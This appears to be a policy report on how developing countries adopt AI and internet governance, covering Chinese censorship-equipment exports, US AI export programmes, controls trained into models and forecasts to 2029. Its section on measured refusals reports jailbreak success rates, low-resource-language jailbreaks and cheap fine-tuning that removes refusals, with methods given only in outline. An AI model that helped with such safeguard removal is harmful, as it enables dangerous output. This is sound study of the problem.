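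Other research has found less reason for alarm. Carter and Carter cite a 2019 study that found no evidence that Chinese engagement increased state repression. The study did not isolate digital equipment, so its finding is compatible with their own results. The political scientist Steven Feldstein found that several governments bought tools of digital repression and then struggled to use them, which may be why Huawei sends engineers. AidData's records stop in 2017, too early to establish whether later packages overcame the problem.

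### The Geedge Networks leak

Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018, sells a more specialised package. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of China's Great Firewall. Journalists and rights organisations spent months studying more than 100,000 of the company's leaked internal documents. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) reports that the files reveal clients in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

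Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) names Kazakhstan as Geedge's first foreign government client. Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war broke out in the Tigray region, and the investigators concluded that its system was meant to detect and respond to unrest.

The files are most detailed on Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), a report by Justice For Myanmar, a covert group that campaigns against the junta, reconstructs the package. Geedge supplied servers, switches and software licences, and ran a pilot between June and November 2022. Its technicians trained staff at the national cyber security centre and showed them how to limit YouTube, control calls on the messaging app Viber, and block virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide the sites a person visits. The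 software came with a three-year warranty that included monthly updates and visits by technicians. After that, the ministry was expected to buy further support, including two engineers on site.

The documents suggest that Geedge's equipment is installed in 26 data centres belonging to 13 internet companies, and that officials can see the results in two command centres. One of the companies, Frontiir, which had received Danish, Norwegian and British investment, denied taking part in censorship or surveillance. In January 2025, more than two years after the pilot began, the junta enacted a cybersecurity law that requires internet providers to keep users' data for up to three years.

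It is less clear how much Geedge controls once a system is running. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) found that clients set their own rules, with local staff using an interface to choose which VPNs to block. But Geedge updates the underlying software from China and shares a database of VPN servers among its customers, so a server that officials discover in one country can soon appear on another's blocklist, even if the two governments have no dealings with each other. Geedge also gave Myanmar's junta a list of 55 apps to block first.

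InterSecLab, a digital forensics group that examined the leak, also found that Geedge shared data about its clients' internet users with students at MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) later reported that the lab's files include website lists that carry the code for Ethiopia and seem to come from monitoring live traffic. A government that buys this package to control its own network may therefore give a foreign institution data about that network.

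Tong and Cai found no explicit orders from the Chinese state in the leak and little about prices or contract terms. They also found no direct evidence that officials in Myanmar had used the system to target particular activists or journalists, although the system enables them to do so.

### Pakistan's filtering system

Pakistan's national filter was first built in 2018 with equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). Geedge replaced it in 2023 with a more capable system that can block VPNs and any website the authorities consider unlawful. The early Geedge version reused some Sandvine hardware, according to slides from Amnesty International's *Shadows of control*. The equipment sits where international cables enter the country, so a few installations can cover a large share of foreign traffic.

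Sandvine left in 2023, before the US Commerce Department restricted trade with it. Dawn (2024), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the department imposed the restriction in February 2024, citing the company's role in mass web monitoring and censorship. Global Voices attributes the departure to pressure from American sanctions, but the restriction came too late to have caused it, though criticism or the threat of sanctions may have. The department lifted the restriction in October 2024, after Sandvine had left several dozen countries.

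A separate system for intercepting phone calls, messages and browsing records comes mostly from Utimaco, a German company, and Datafusion, an Emirati one. Pakistan's telecoms regulator requires phone companies to install it, and the armed forces and the main intelligence agency use it. Officials enter a phone number to see its owner's calls, texts and location. They can read pages on unencrypted websites, but on encrypted ones they see only which site the person visited. Amnesty International estimates that the system can monitor more than four million people at once. Pakistani law requires warrants for some surveillance, but Amnesty International says authorities often ignore this.

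American and French companies supplied smaller parts of the new filter. Thales, the French company whose subsidiary made the software that enforces Geedge's licences, said its product has nothing to do with surveillance. Pakistan assembled its controls from suppliers in at least six countries, and only one of those suppliers was Chinese, so the project was not simply a Chinese export.

Sheffey and colleagues tested the million most popular websites from connections in several countries. About 19,400 were blocked in Pakistan and 1,700 in Myanmar, although both governments had bought from Geedge. This suggests that buying from the same supplier does not give governments the same blocklist. The tests cannot identify whose equipment blocked a site, and the higher count does not show that Pakistan is more repressive, since a country can block many pornographic sites and leave political ones alone.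 Sheffey and colleagues note that blocklists are rare in the leaked files because they count as customer data.

### What the buyer decides

The buying country's institutions largely determine how the equipment is used. Carter and Carter's results support this most directly for shutdowns and filtering. In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei contracts, the president quietly created a unit in 2018 that gathered confidential personal data from across the government. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, the legislature held hearings, senior officials resigned and the president closed the unit. Uganda's constitution also guaranteed privacy, but no institution could make the president respect those guarantees.

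Elections alone do not stop governments from using Huawei's technology for repression. Zambia's security forces reportedly tracked and arrested local journalists with Huawei's help under Edward Lungu, an elected president. Carter and Carter examined the parts of democracy separately and found that an organised civil society, working courts and free media seemed to offer protection. Democracies that were weak in these respects were more likely to shut down the internet or monitor social media after buying from Huawei, though still unlikely to filter websites or arrest people. *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, Fefer's summary of the study, connects this to India, which shuts down the internet more often than most countries. But India's shutdowns do not depend on Huawei, since a government can order phone companies to cut service.

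The supplier widens the choices open to a government's institutions. A government that wanted to block VPNs in 2015 might have lacked the engineers to do it. The Globe and Mail reports that internet providers used to install a ready-made product with a simple list of banned sites and leave it alone, whereas a government can now pay a company to send a team and keep the system up to date. This help removes the shortage of skill that Feldstein found, so a government's weak technical capacity protects citizens less than it once did.

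Export controls on a single company have limited effect when buyers can switch to another supplier. Pakistan replaced Sandvine's system within the year, and the new system ran partly on Sandvine hardware. Restricting all the main suppliers might raise the price or delay the purchase, but it would require cooperation from China, where the replacement came from.

The equipment a country buys can also follow a different model from its laws. Kazakhstan and Ethiopia modeled their AI rules on the EU's, but both bought filtering systems from Geedge, and neither needed an AI law to buy them.

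## AI packages and the controls built into models

Companies and governments now offer AI abroad much as Huawei sold safe cities, combining technology with money and training. Unlike a camera system, an AI package includes a model whose developer has already decided which requests it should answer or refuse. A government that adopts the model also adopts those decisions, regardless of its own laws.

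### The American export programme

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which aims to have other countries adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models". It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer packages with five layers:

- hardware such as chips and servers, with cloud services and networking
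- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security measures
- applications for fields such as health care and farming

The order offers the chosen groups priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. It also makes the secretary of state responsible for helping partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulation and for analysing foreign rules that may hold back American products. A government that wants a subsidised package may therefore discuss both the package and its AI bill with the same officials.

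The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), published in April, sets out the detailed conditions. An American company must lead each consortium. The Commerce Department presumes that hardware qualifies if at least 51 per cent of its value is American, and the model's owner must normally be majority American. An American firm can also adapt and support a foreign open-weight model, unless the model comes from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The same exclusion applies to local partners, so a Kenyan installer with a Chinese majority owner could not work on a package.

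These conditions fall mainly on sellers. Buyers face export controls on how they use the technology, but the call includes no request for them to pass laws. It specifies cybersecurity measures that meet American or comparable standards. Neither the required contents of a proposal nor the selection criteria mention testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

The department had received 78 applications by the 30 June deadline (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). It had meant to decide on each one within 60 days of finding it complete, but named the first 33 groups only in mid-November. By then the programme was called the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", with faster export reviews and priority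 referrals for federal financing (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). From 30 November, companies could also apply for support with a single deal without having to offer all five layers.

Applicants to the AI exports programme did not need a named buyer, and designation does not guarantee a sale, financing or an export licence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme should serve as economic statecraft and not merely approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

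At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, urged developing countries to adopt AI quickly instead of aiming for full self-sufficiency, and rejected global governance of AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also announced a new fund at the World Bank and Peace Corps volunteers to help countries use AI applications.

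### Deals between companies and governments

American AI companies have also made their own agreements with governments. OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025, offering partner countries help with domestic data centres, a version of ChatGPT for their citizens, and money for local startups. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Early partners, such as the United Arab Emirates and Norway, were rich countries.

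OpenAI's education deals are smaller. The company says ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, reaches more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers in Estonia. Greece signed a memorandum covering secondary schools and startups. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that all Maltese citizens would get ChatGPT Plus and a course in using AI (OpenAI, 2026).

Rwanda and Armenia are two developing countries that have made agreements with AI companies. Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic. Anthropic and Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation have both described it, the ministry in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. OpenAI announced in its education newsletter that Armenia's education ministry had agreed to a project with OpenAI and Firebird, an AI infrastructure company.

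| | Rwanda and Anthropic | Armenia, OpenAI and Firebird |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Claude and Claude Code for government developers, 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, support for health programmes | ChatGPT Edu and the coding tool Codex for 50,000 students, teachers and researchers |
| Financed | Credits for use of Anthropic's models; neither announcement gives a sum | A joint project of the ministry and the two companies |
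| Trained | Government developers, and public servants in basic AI skills | OpenAI's country programme offers teachers courses and certificates |
| Required | Neither announcement lists duties for Rwanda | OpenAI's programme usually starts with teachers and gives school pupils access through small pilots |

The sums are probably modest. At the usual $20 a month, 2,000 Claude Pro licences would cost $480,000 a year, while the Huawei projects that Carter and Carter studied averaged about $10 million each. Qatar's agreement with Washington allows it to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

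Both suppliers also have usage policies that ban purposes such as fraud and some kinds of surveillance. A ministry that builds a service on their models has to follow those policies as well as its own country's law, and the supplier can change the policies without approval from that country's parliament.

### Chinese offers

Chinese companies offer cloud services and release models that anyone can download. When Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt in 2024, it also presented an Arabic language model. In early 2025 Huawei and Alibaba began hosting models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had just become famous. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. A customer can therefore rent the same Chinese model from a Chinese or an American cloud provider, or run it in a local data centre.

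Local developers have built their own models on Chinese ones. The Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI based its Sunflower models, which cover most of Uganda's languages, on Qwen 3. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model also based on Qwen. Neither needed an agreement with Beijing, so a count of government deals would miss this part of China's influence.

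Malaysia's government distanced itself from one attempt at a fuller Chinese package. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister announced that a local company, Skyvast, would run DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips in what she presented as a national AI system. She withdrew the remarks within days, and the trade ministry described the project as a private one, not based on any agreement between governments. A week before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export controls. The timing is consistent with coercion, though Malaysia did not say that Washington had asked it to back away.

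### How a model carries rules with it

A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and the choice of documents affects what the model can say. It then trains the model on examples of good and bad answers, which teach it to refuse some requests and to handle political subjects in a particular way. What the model learns is stored in the weights, the numbers that make up the model. When the developer also hosts the model, it can add standing instructions and a separate filter that blocks some questions or answers.

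A government that uses a hosted model gets all of these controls. If it downloads the weights, it avoids the host's filter but keeps whatever training put into the model. *R1dacted* (2025), by Naseh and colleagues, studied copies of DeepSeek's R1 running outside the company's service and found that they still refused many questions about Chinese politics that other models answered.

Chinese law helps shape that training. A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national one, required companies to keep at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Like the labelling rules, the standard covers services offered to the public in China, but a company that publishes the same model abroad also exports the effects of complying with it.

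The American government also takes an interest in how models answer political questions. On the day Trump signed the export order, he signed another that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, as his administration defines those terms. The second order does not apply to foreign buyers, but if training one model is cheaper than training two, a developer may sell the same model, with the same political answers, in Nairobi. Firms apply EU rules worldwide for similar reasons, which Bradford calls the de facto Brussels effect.

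A control built into a model also works differently from a copied statute. Kenya's data protection regulator took four years to issue its first fines, whereas a model can refuse from the first question, without an inspector or court. A developer may train its model to withhold information about lethal doses. A nurse in Kigali who asks how much of a drug is dangerous might then get a refusal intended for other users, and the health ministry could ask the supplier for an exception but not order one.

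### Measured censorship and refusals

In tests, Chinese models have refused questions about Chinese politics far more often than American models. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that makes testing software, tested DeepSeek's R1 with 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. R1 refused about 85 per cent of them, often with long nationalistic statements. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) used a broader set of 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, against less than 3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek's refusal rate was higher in Promptfoo's test largely because Promptfoo chose its prompts to provoke refusals.

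A model can censor by refusing to answer, but also by presenting the official line as fact. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI later found heavy censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when it was tested in Chinese, but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. Pan and Xu, by contrast, found more censorship in Chinese models than in foreign ones even when they asked in English. How much censorship a user in Kampala or Lima encounters therefore depends on the model and the language.

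Safety refusals, which stop a model from helping with crimes or weapons, show a different pattern. Testers measure them by sending harmful requests with a jailbreak, wording designed to get around the refusal. In January 2025, Cisco, a network equipment company, took 50 harmful requests from a standard English set and used an automated method to find jailbreaks for each model. CAISI used a common jailbreak on openly malicious requests.

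| Test | Chinese model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco: attacks that succeeded | DeepSeek R1, 100% | Llama 3.1 405B, 96%; GPT-4o, 86%; o1-preview, 26% |
| CAISI: malicious requests answered | DeepSeek R1-0528, 94% | Comparison models, 8% |

Llama, an American open-weight model, did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, so nationality alone does not explain the results. Cisco's test used only 50 requests, and the developers of all these models have since released newer ones. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export programme and has an interest in making Chinese models look unsafe. However, CAISI's findings on DeepSeek agree with Cisco's, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for the choice of prompts alone to explain.

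In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong and colleagues measured how far refusals weaken in languages that are scarce in training data. They used a translation service to put 520 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, Scots Gaelic and Hmong. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English, 53 per cent in Zulu, and 79 per cent when an attacker could try several of the scarce languages in turn.

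GPT-4 is long out of date and developers have had time to respond, but safeguards still varied by language and type of harm in a 2025 exercise in which Kenya took part. The government institutes put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages. They also compared automated graders with human reviewers and found that the graders were not equally reliable, so a ministry cannot simply rely on another model to check answers in Kinyarwanda. Rwanda may have taken on the developer's safety rules, but those rules may protect its Kinyarwanda speakers less well than its English speakers.

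### What open weights change

The buyer of an open-weight model can retrain it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's model without the political censorship. Its staff identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors and used some 40,000 prompts in several languages to train the model to answer questions about them. Perplexity reported that the model's reasoning had not suffered.

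*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), by Rager and colleagues, found that a smaller version of R1 1776 answered the censored questions, but gave the official Chinese answers again when they ran it in compressed form. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that a model fits on cheaper machines, and a ministry with a small budget is likely to use it. A government that removes unwanted controls should therefore test the exact version it plans to run.

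Users who can download and retrain a model can also weaken its safety training. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, after which it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. A government can use this method to stop a medical assistant from refusing ordinary questions, but a criminal can use it too. Buying a safer model later does not remove the copies already in circulation.

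Open weights also protect the buyer from the supplier. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, and Alibaba uses a similar licence for most Qwen models. Either company could stop publishing new versions but could not switch off a copy on a server in Kampala. Customers of a hosted model have no such protection, as Anthropic's users found in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

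Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The public could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went mostly to vetted organisations, according to DW. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

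The letter cited national security without giving specifics, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials believed there was a way to jailbreak the models. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company called the order disproportionate and a reversal of American policy. Since April the same department had been inviting companies to sell American AI to the world, and the deadline for applications was 18 days away.

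The US order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. An ordinary login does not establish a user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need access controls based on nationality. With such controls, a company could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users.

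Commerce lifted the order, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both foreign and American users had lost the two models for 19 days. The practical damage was probably small, because few organisations would have rebuilt a service around a model only three days old, and the order did not name Anthropic's older models. If the order had come a year after release, it could have stopped hospital or tax systems in several countries at once. Rwanda's government developers, who use Claude under the memorandum, count as foreign nationals under the order's definition, and neither side promised them continued access in its announcement.

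An open-weight model avoids this risk but still needs chips, and the US government controls exports of many of them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian firm that wants to run Qwen in its own data centre may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American cloud company operating in Brazil does not need.

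The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, also lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, including import restrictions and new licence requirements. This is the clearest case of coercion among the AI measures covered here, because the coercer, the policy it wants and the means of pressure are all on record. But that policy is the enforcement of American export controls, and the rule does not require those countries to regulate how anyone builds or tests a model.

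## Which AI governance models developing countries will adopt

Developing countries have taken their internet and AI rules from treaties, European statutes, UNESCO questionnaires and equipment suppliers, often from several at once. Their choices follow a few patterns that can be used to predict which models they will adopt, though some patterns are much better supported than others.

### Six rules of prediction

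The best-supported rule is that a law's text spreads faster than its enforcement. South Africa took ten years to get from a data protection act to a first fine, Brazil took five and Kenya four. Indonesia passed its data protection law in 2022, but *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists it among the countries that have only recently introduced an enforcement agency. Counts of data protection laws also support the rule. Greenleaf found that 172 countries had enacted one by March 2025, while Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* counted only laws in effect. Stricter definitions probably explain part of the 28-country gap, and laws not yet in force may explain some of the rest.

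Laws are enforced much sooner when they give power to an existing agency. Tanzanian police and prosecutors soon began using the country's cybercrime act, and Indonesia blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 under a 2020 regulation. The evidence for this pattern comes from about half a dozen countries, of which only Ethiopia lacks an experienced internet regulator.

Governments also use different templates for different purposes. Kazakhstan and Ethiopia turned to the EU for AI rules and to the Chinese company Geedge for network filters. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the same pattern, in which a government may take data protection rules from the EU, cloud services from American firms, infrastructure from China and ethical principles from UNESCO. The evidence that this happens is strong, but the pattern is of little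 use for forecasting unless one knows which template a government will choose for which purpose. The best available clue is which ministry drafts the rules. Security ministries tend to draw on national criminal law and on states with similar politics, while science and technology ministries tend to draw on the EU or UNESCO. The evidence for this difference between ministries is thin and comes mostly from Vietnam.

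Copied laws often lose safeguards and gain local offences, as in Tanzania, Turkey and Vietnam. The evidence for this is moderate, because researchers who study copied laws tend to pick repressive ones. Competitive democracies can add offences too. Kenya's AI bill of 2026 would have punished harmful deepfakes and other offences with up to two years in prison, whereas the EU's AI Act relies on fines.

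There is weaker evidence that a market reward speeds copying. In its map of GDPR-style laws, CEPA attributes their spread partly to shared concerns and partly to a wish to keep data flowing with Europe. It says Albania's 2024 law explicitly aligns with the GDPR, but Albania had a privacy law from 2008, so Europe influenced the text rather than the decision to legislate. Peru, Kazakhstan and Vietnam copied parts of the EU's AI Act without any comparable reward. Copying therefore doesn't require a reward, though the lack of one is a reason to expect AI laws to spread more slowly than data protection laws.

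A country's institutions largely determine how its officials use the equipment it buys. The evidence is moderate, because Carter and Carter's results do not clearly show this effect for social media monitoring.

### Testing the rules on Vietnam

Several of these rules are based partly on Vietnam's case, so it is not a fair test of them. A partial remedy is to ask what a forecaster with the same rules could have predicted before each law passed, using only the facts available then.

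At the start of 2018, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security was drafting a cybersecurity law. A forecaster would have correctly expected a binding statute with political offences, close to China's law or to Vietnam's own criminal code. They would probably have missed the data storage clause, which differs from China's, and could not have determined how much China's law influenced Vietnam's.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a separate AI law on 10 December 2025, although in July a sensible forecaster would have put the chance of one by December below 10 per cent. At the time, Vietnam had just passed a digital industry law with AI rules in it, Peru was the only developing country with a statute on the EU pattern, and the EU offered no reward for copying its approach.

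The six rules would have predicted the law better once the science ministry had begun drafting. Someone applying them then would have expected European categories, vague duties, weaker limits on the state and a new offence, all of which were in the final law. But none of the rules would have predicted that the duties on general-purpose models would be deleted.

| Rule of prediction | Cybersecurity law, 2018 | AI law, 2025 |
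|---|---|---|
| Text spreads faster than enforcement | Half right: removals rose, but a 2022 decree softened the storage duty | Right so far: 18 of 35 articles leave details to later regulations |
| Existing agencies bring early enforcement | Right | Right so far: the science ministry had no comparable force |
| Different templates for different jobs | Right | Right, once the science ministry was drafting |
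| Copies lose safeguards and gain offences | Partly right: most offences were already Vietnamese | Right |
| A market reward speeds copying | No reward to test | Wrong: Vietnam copied quickly without one |
| Institutions decide what equipment does | Not tested | Not tested |

The rules would therefore have predicted the 2018 law and most of the 2025 law's content, but not its timing. They still do better than a forecast that Vietnam copies one foreign power, because a forecast based on China would have been wrong in 2025 and one based on the EU would have been wrong in 2018.

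### The forecast by type of country

The countries in the next table differ in how far courts, press and parliament restrain the executive, what they sell abroad, and who supplies their technology. The entries describe their most likely positions at the end of 2029.

| Type of country | AI strategy | Risk-tier law | Content rule | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and press restrain the executive; wants European and American digital business; mainly American cloud services and models (Brazil, Kenya) | In place, with UNESCO or OECD principles | EU-style bill that takes years and loses provisions to industry; a minority pass | Deepfakes and children's safety first; courts remove some powers | Rare; Brazil is the likeliest |
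| Strong executive; exports to rival blocs; mixed suppliers (Vietnam, Kazakhstan) | In place | EU categories, passed quickly if the government wants them; details left to decrees | Binding, with fast removal orders and political offences | May appear in drafts, but unlikely to survive |
| Security agencies outweigh courts; sells Europe goods but few data services; Chinese network equipment (Pakistan, Ethiopia) | In place, mainly about using AI | Unlikely in Pakistan; possible in Ethiopia, with little enforcement | Binding, and backed by network filtering | None |
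| Small administration; depends on aid; buys from whoever brings finance (Lesotho, Vanuatu) | Usually in place, with UNESCO or regional help | Very unlikely without a regional model law | Cybercrime law, sometimes with an added speech offence | None |

The forecasts differ more between columns than between rows. Nearly every government will have an AI strategy and almost none will impose duties on frontier developers, so most of the uncertainty is in the risk-tier column. Brazil is the most likely exception on frontier duties because it has the largest market in its row and so the most leverage. A country's main technology supplier has the least influence on its AI statute and the most on what its police and telecoms regulator can do without one.

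### Kenya

Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, and Senator Karen Nyamu then sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026. Under the bill, an AI commissioner would have registered and audited AI systems, and a separate authority would have set standards and run supervised trials. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Senate committee on information and communication technology rejected the bill in October.

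The committee judged the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry. Fines could have reached 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or a percentage of turnover. Kenya's Data Protection Act uses the same fixed sum, so that figure probably came from domestic law, not Europe. Such a fine could close a startup that adapts open-source tools for farmers but would barely affect a frontier developer. By 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate drop the bill and wait for a national policy (Whitehead 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

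Kenya's next general election is due in August 2027, and unfinished bills lapse when a parliament ends, so an AI bill would probably have to be reintroduced in late 2027 or 2028. Demand for it is likely to come from people affected by automated decisions. Monyango argues in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that institutions must answer for their algorithmic decisions in hiring, lending and insurance. The debate also touches on frontier risks. Kimaiyo, in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, links the planned policy to the AI Safety Report 2026, which presents evidence on AI for policymakers but makes no specific recommendations.

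Kenya's content rules are further ahead. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the government has pursued amendments to its cybercrime law alongside the bill and the strategy. Raymond Omollo, a senior internal security official, defended this approach by citing the risk that people would use AI to manipulate opinion before the election. The High Court has limited the government's efforts by striking down a law that let it block websites without a court order, in a ruling reported at the start of July 2026.

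### Indonesia

Indonesia falls between the first two rows. Its elections are competitive and its press is active, but its communications ministry can block an online service within days.

In Indonesia, the ministry has sent the State Secretariat drafts of two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one setting out a roadmap for 2026 to 2029. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) describes them as broad principles combined with efforts to attract investment. In September the government was still preparing the ethics rules, according to *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (Antara News, 2026). The deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said a ten-year policy would be too slow to change as the technology advanced. That month the editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) argued that executive orders and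 decrees were not enough for such a consequential technology.

An Indonesian AI statute is some way off. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports that a parliamentary commission asked in November for an AI bill to go on the 2027 legislative programme. Bob Hasan, who chairs the body that compiles the programme, said the bill could join the short-term list only if its academic draft, the study that accompanies a bill in Indonesia, was available. Otherwise it would go on the medium-term list. The commission is still working on cybersecurity and broadcasting bills, so controls on networks and content are ahead of AI in the queue.

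Indonesia's statements about AI developers have no legal force so far. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, supported building safety into AI from the design stage (Antara News, *Indonesia urges 'safety by design' in global AI development*, 2026). Her ministry also called on platforms to be more open about their use of AI (Antara News, *Indonesia urges platforms to disclose AI, algorithm practices*, 2026). By 2029, Indonesia will most likely have two presidential regulations and stricter rules for platforms, with an AI statute still in parliament.

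### Pakistan

Pakistan belongs in the third row. Its National AI Policy 2025 aims to make AI part of public governance by 2035, in areas such as health, taxation and education. Pakistan Today's *AI-enabled Public Governance in Pakistan* (2026), an opinion article, lists privacy, cybersecurity and skills shortages as the main difficulties. According to Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026), the minister for parliamentary affairs, Tariq Fazal Chaudhry, told the Senate in October 2026 that one of the government's most significant upcoming measures was a programme to develop a national AI "ecosystem". The policy and the programme are mainly about using and funding AI.

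Pakistan's controls on online content are much more developed than its AI rules. In January 2025 parliament amended the 2016 cybercrime act to punish false information online with up to three years in prison, an offence that can cover a deepfake without mentioning AI. The authorities also have a national filter and a phone interception system, which Kenya's government would have to defend in court. A risk-tier AI law would place new duties on ministries that are trying to adopt AI quickly, and no foreign market currently rewards Pakistan for passing one.

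### Claims for the end of 2029

In the claims below, a developing country is one on the World Bank's July 2025 list of low- and middle-income economies, which excludes Chile. A risk-tier law is a binding law that puts heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. "More" means in addition to Peru, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. The probabilities are this report's own judgements.

| Claim, as of 31 December 2029 | Probability | Base rate | Refuted by |
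|---|---|---|---|
| At least three more developing countries have enacted a risk-tier law | 75% | 0.9 a year for AI since 2023; 2.0 to 3.3 a year for data protection | Two or fewer |
| Fewer than ten more have done so | 80% | The same | A tenth law |
| At least two of Peru, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have published no fine for breach of duties on high-risk AI | 75% | One of three data protection regulators fined within four years | Published fines in two of them |
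| At least six developing countries with no such rule in December 2026 require labels on AI-generated media | 80% | 13 countries adopted platform rules within about three years of Germany's act | Five or fewer |
| At most one developing country other than China legally requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities | 80% | None of three enacted laws | Two such duties in force |
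| Kenya has not enacted a dedicated AI act | 70% | Six of nine EU-style bills had not become law | Presidential assent |
| Indonesia's parliament has not passed a dedicated AI act | 70% | Data protection law took 32 months in parliament | Passage |
| Pakistan has not enacted a risk-tier law | 90% | About 2% of developing countries enacted one in 3.4 years | Enactment |

The first two claims cover 3.07 years, from 5 December 2026 to the end of 2029. By Greenleaf's counts, countries adopted data protection laws at 2.0 a year up to 2011 (76 laws in 38 years), at 3.3 a year on average up to 2025, and at 5.4 a year since 2020. If AI laws spread at those rates, the period would produce 6.1, 10.1 or 16.6 new ones. They have spread more slowly so far. Three developing countries have passed AI laws in the 3.4 years since Peru did so in July 2023, or 0.88 a year, which would produce 2.7 more.

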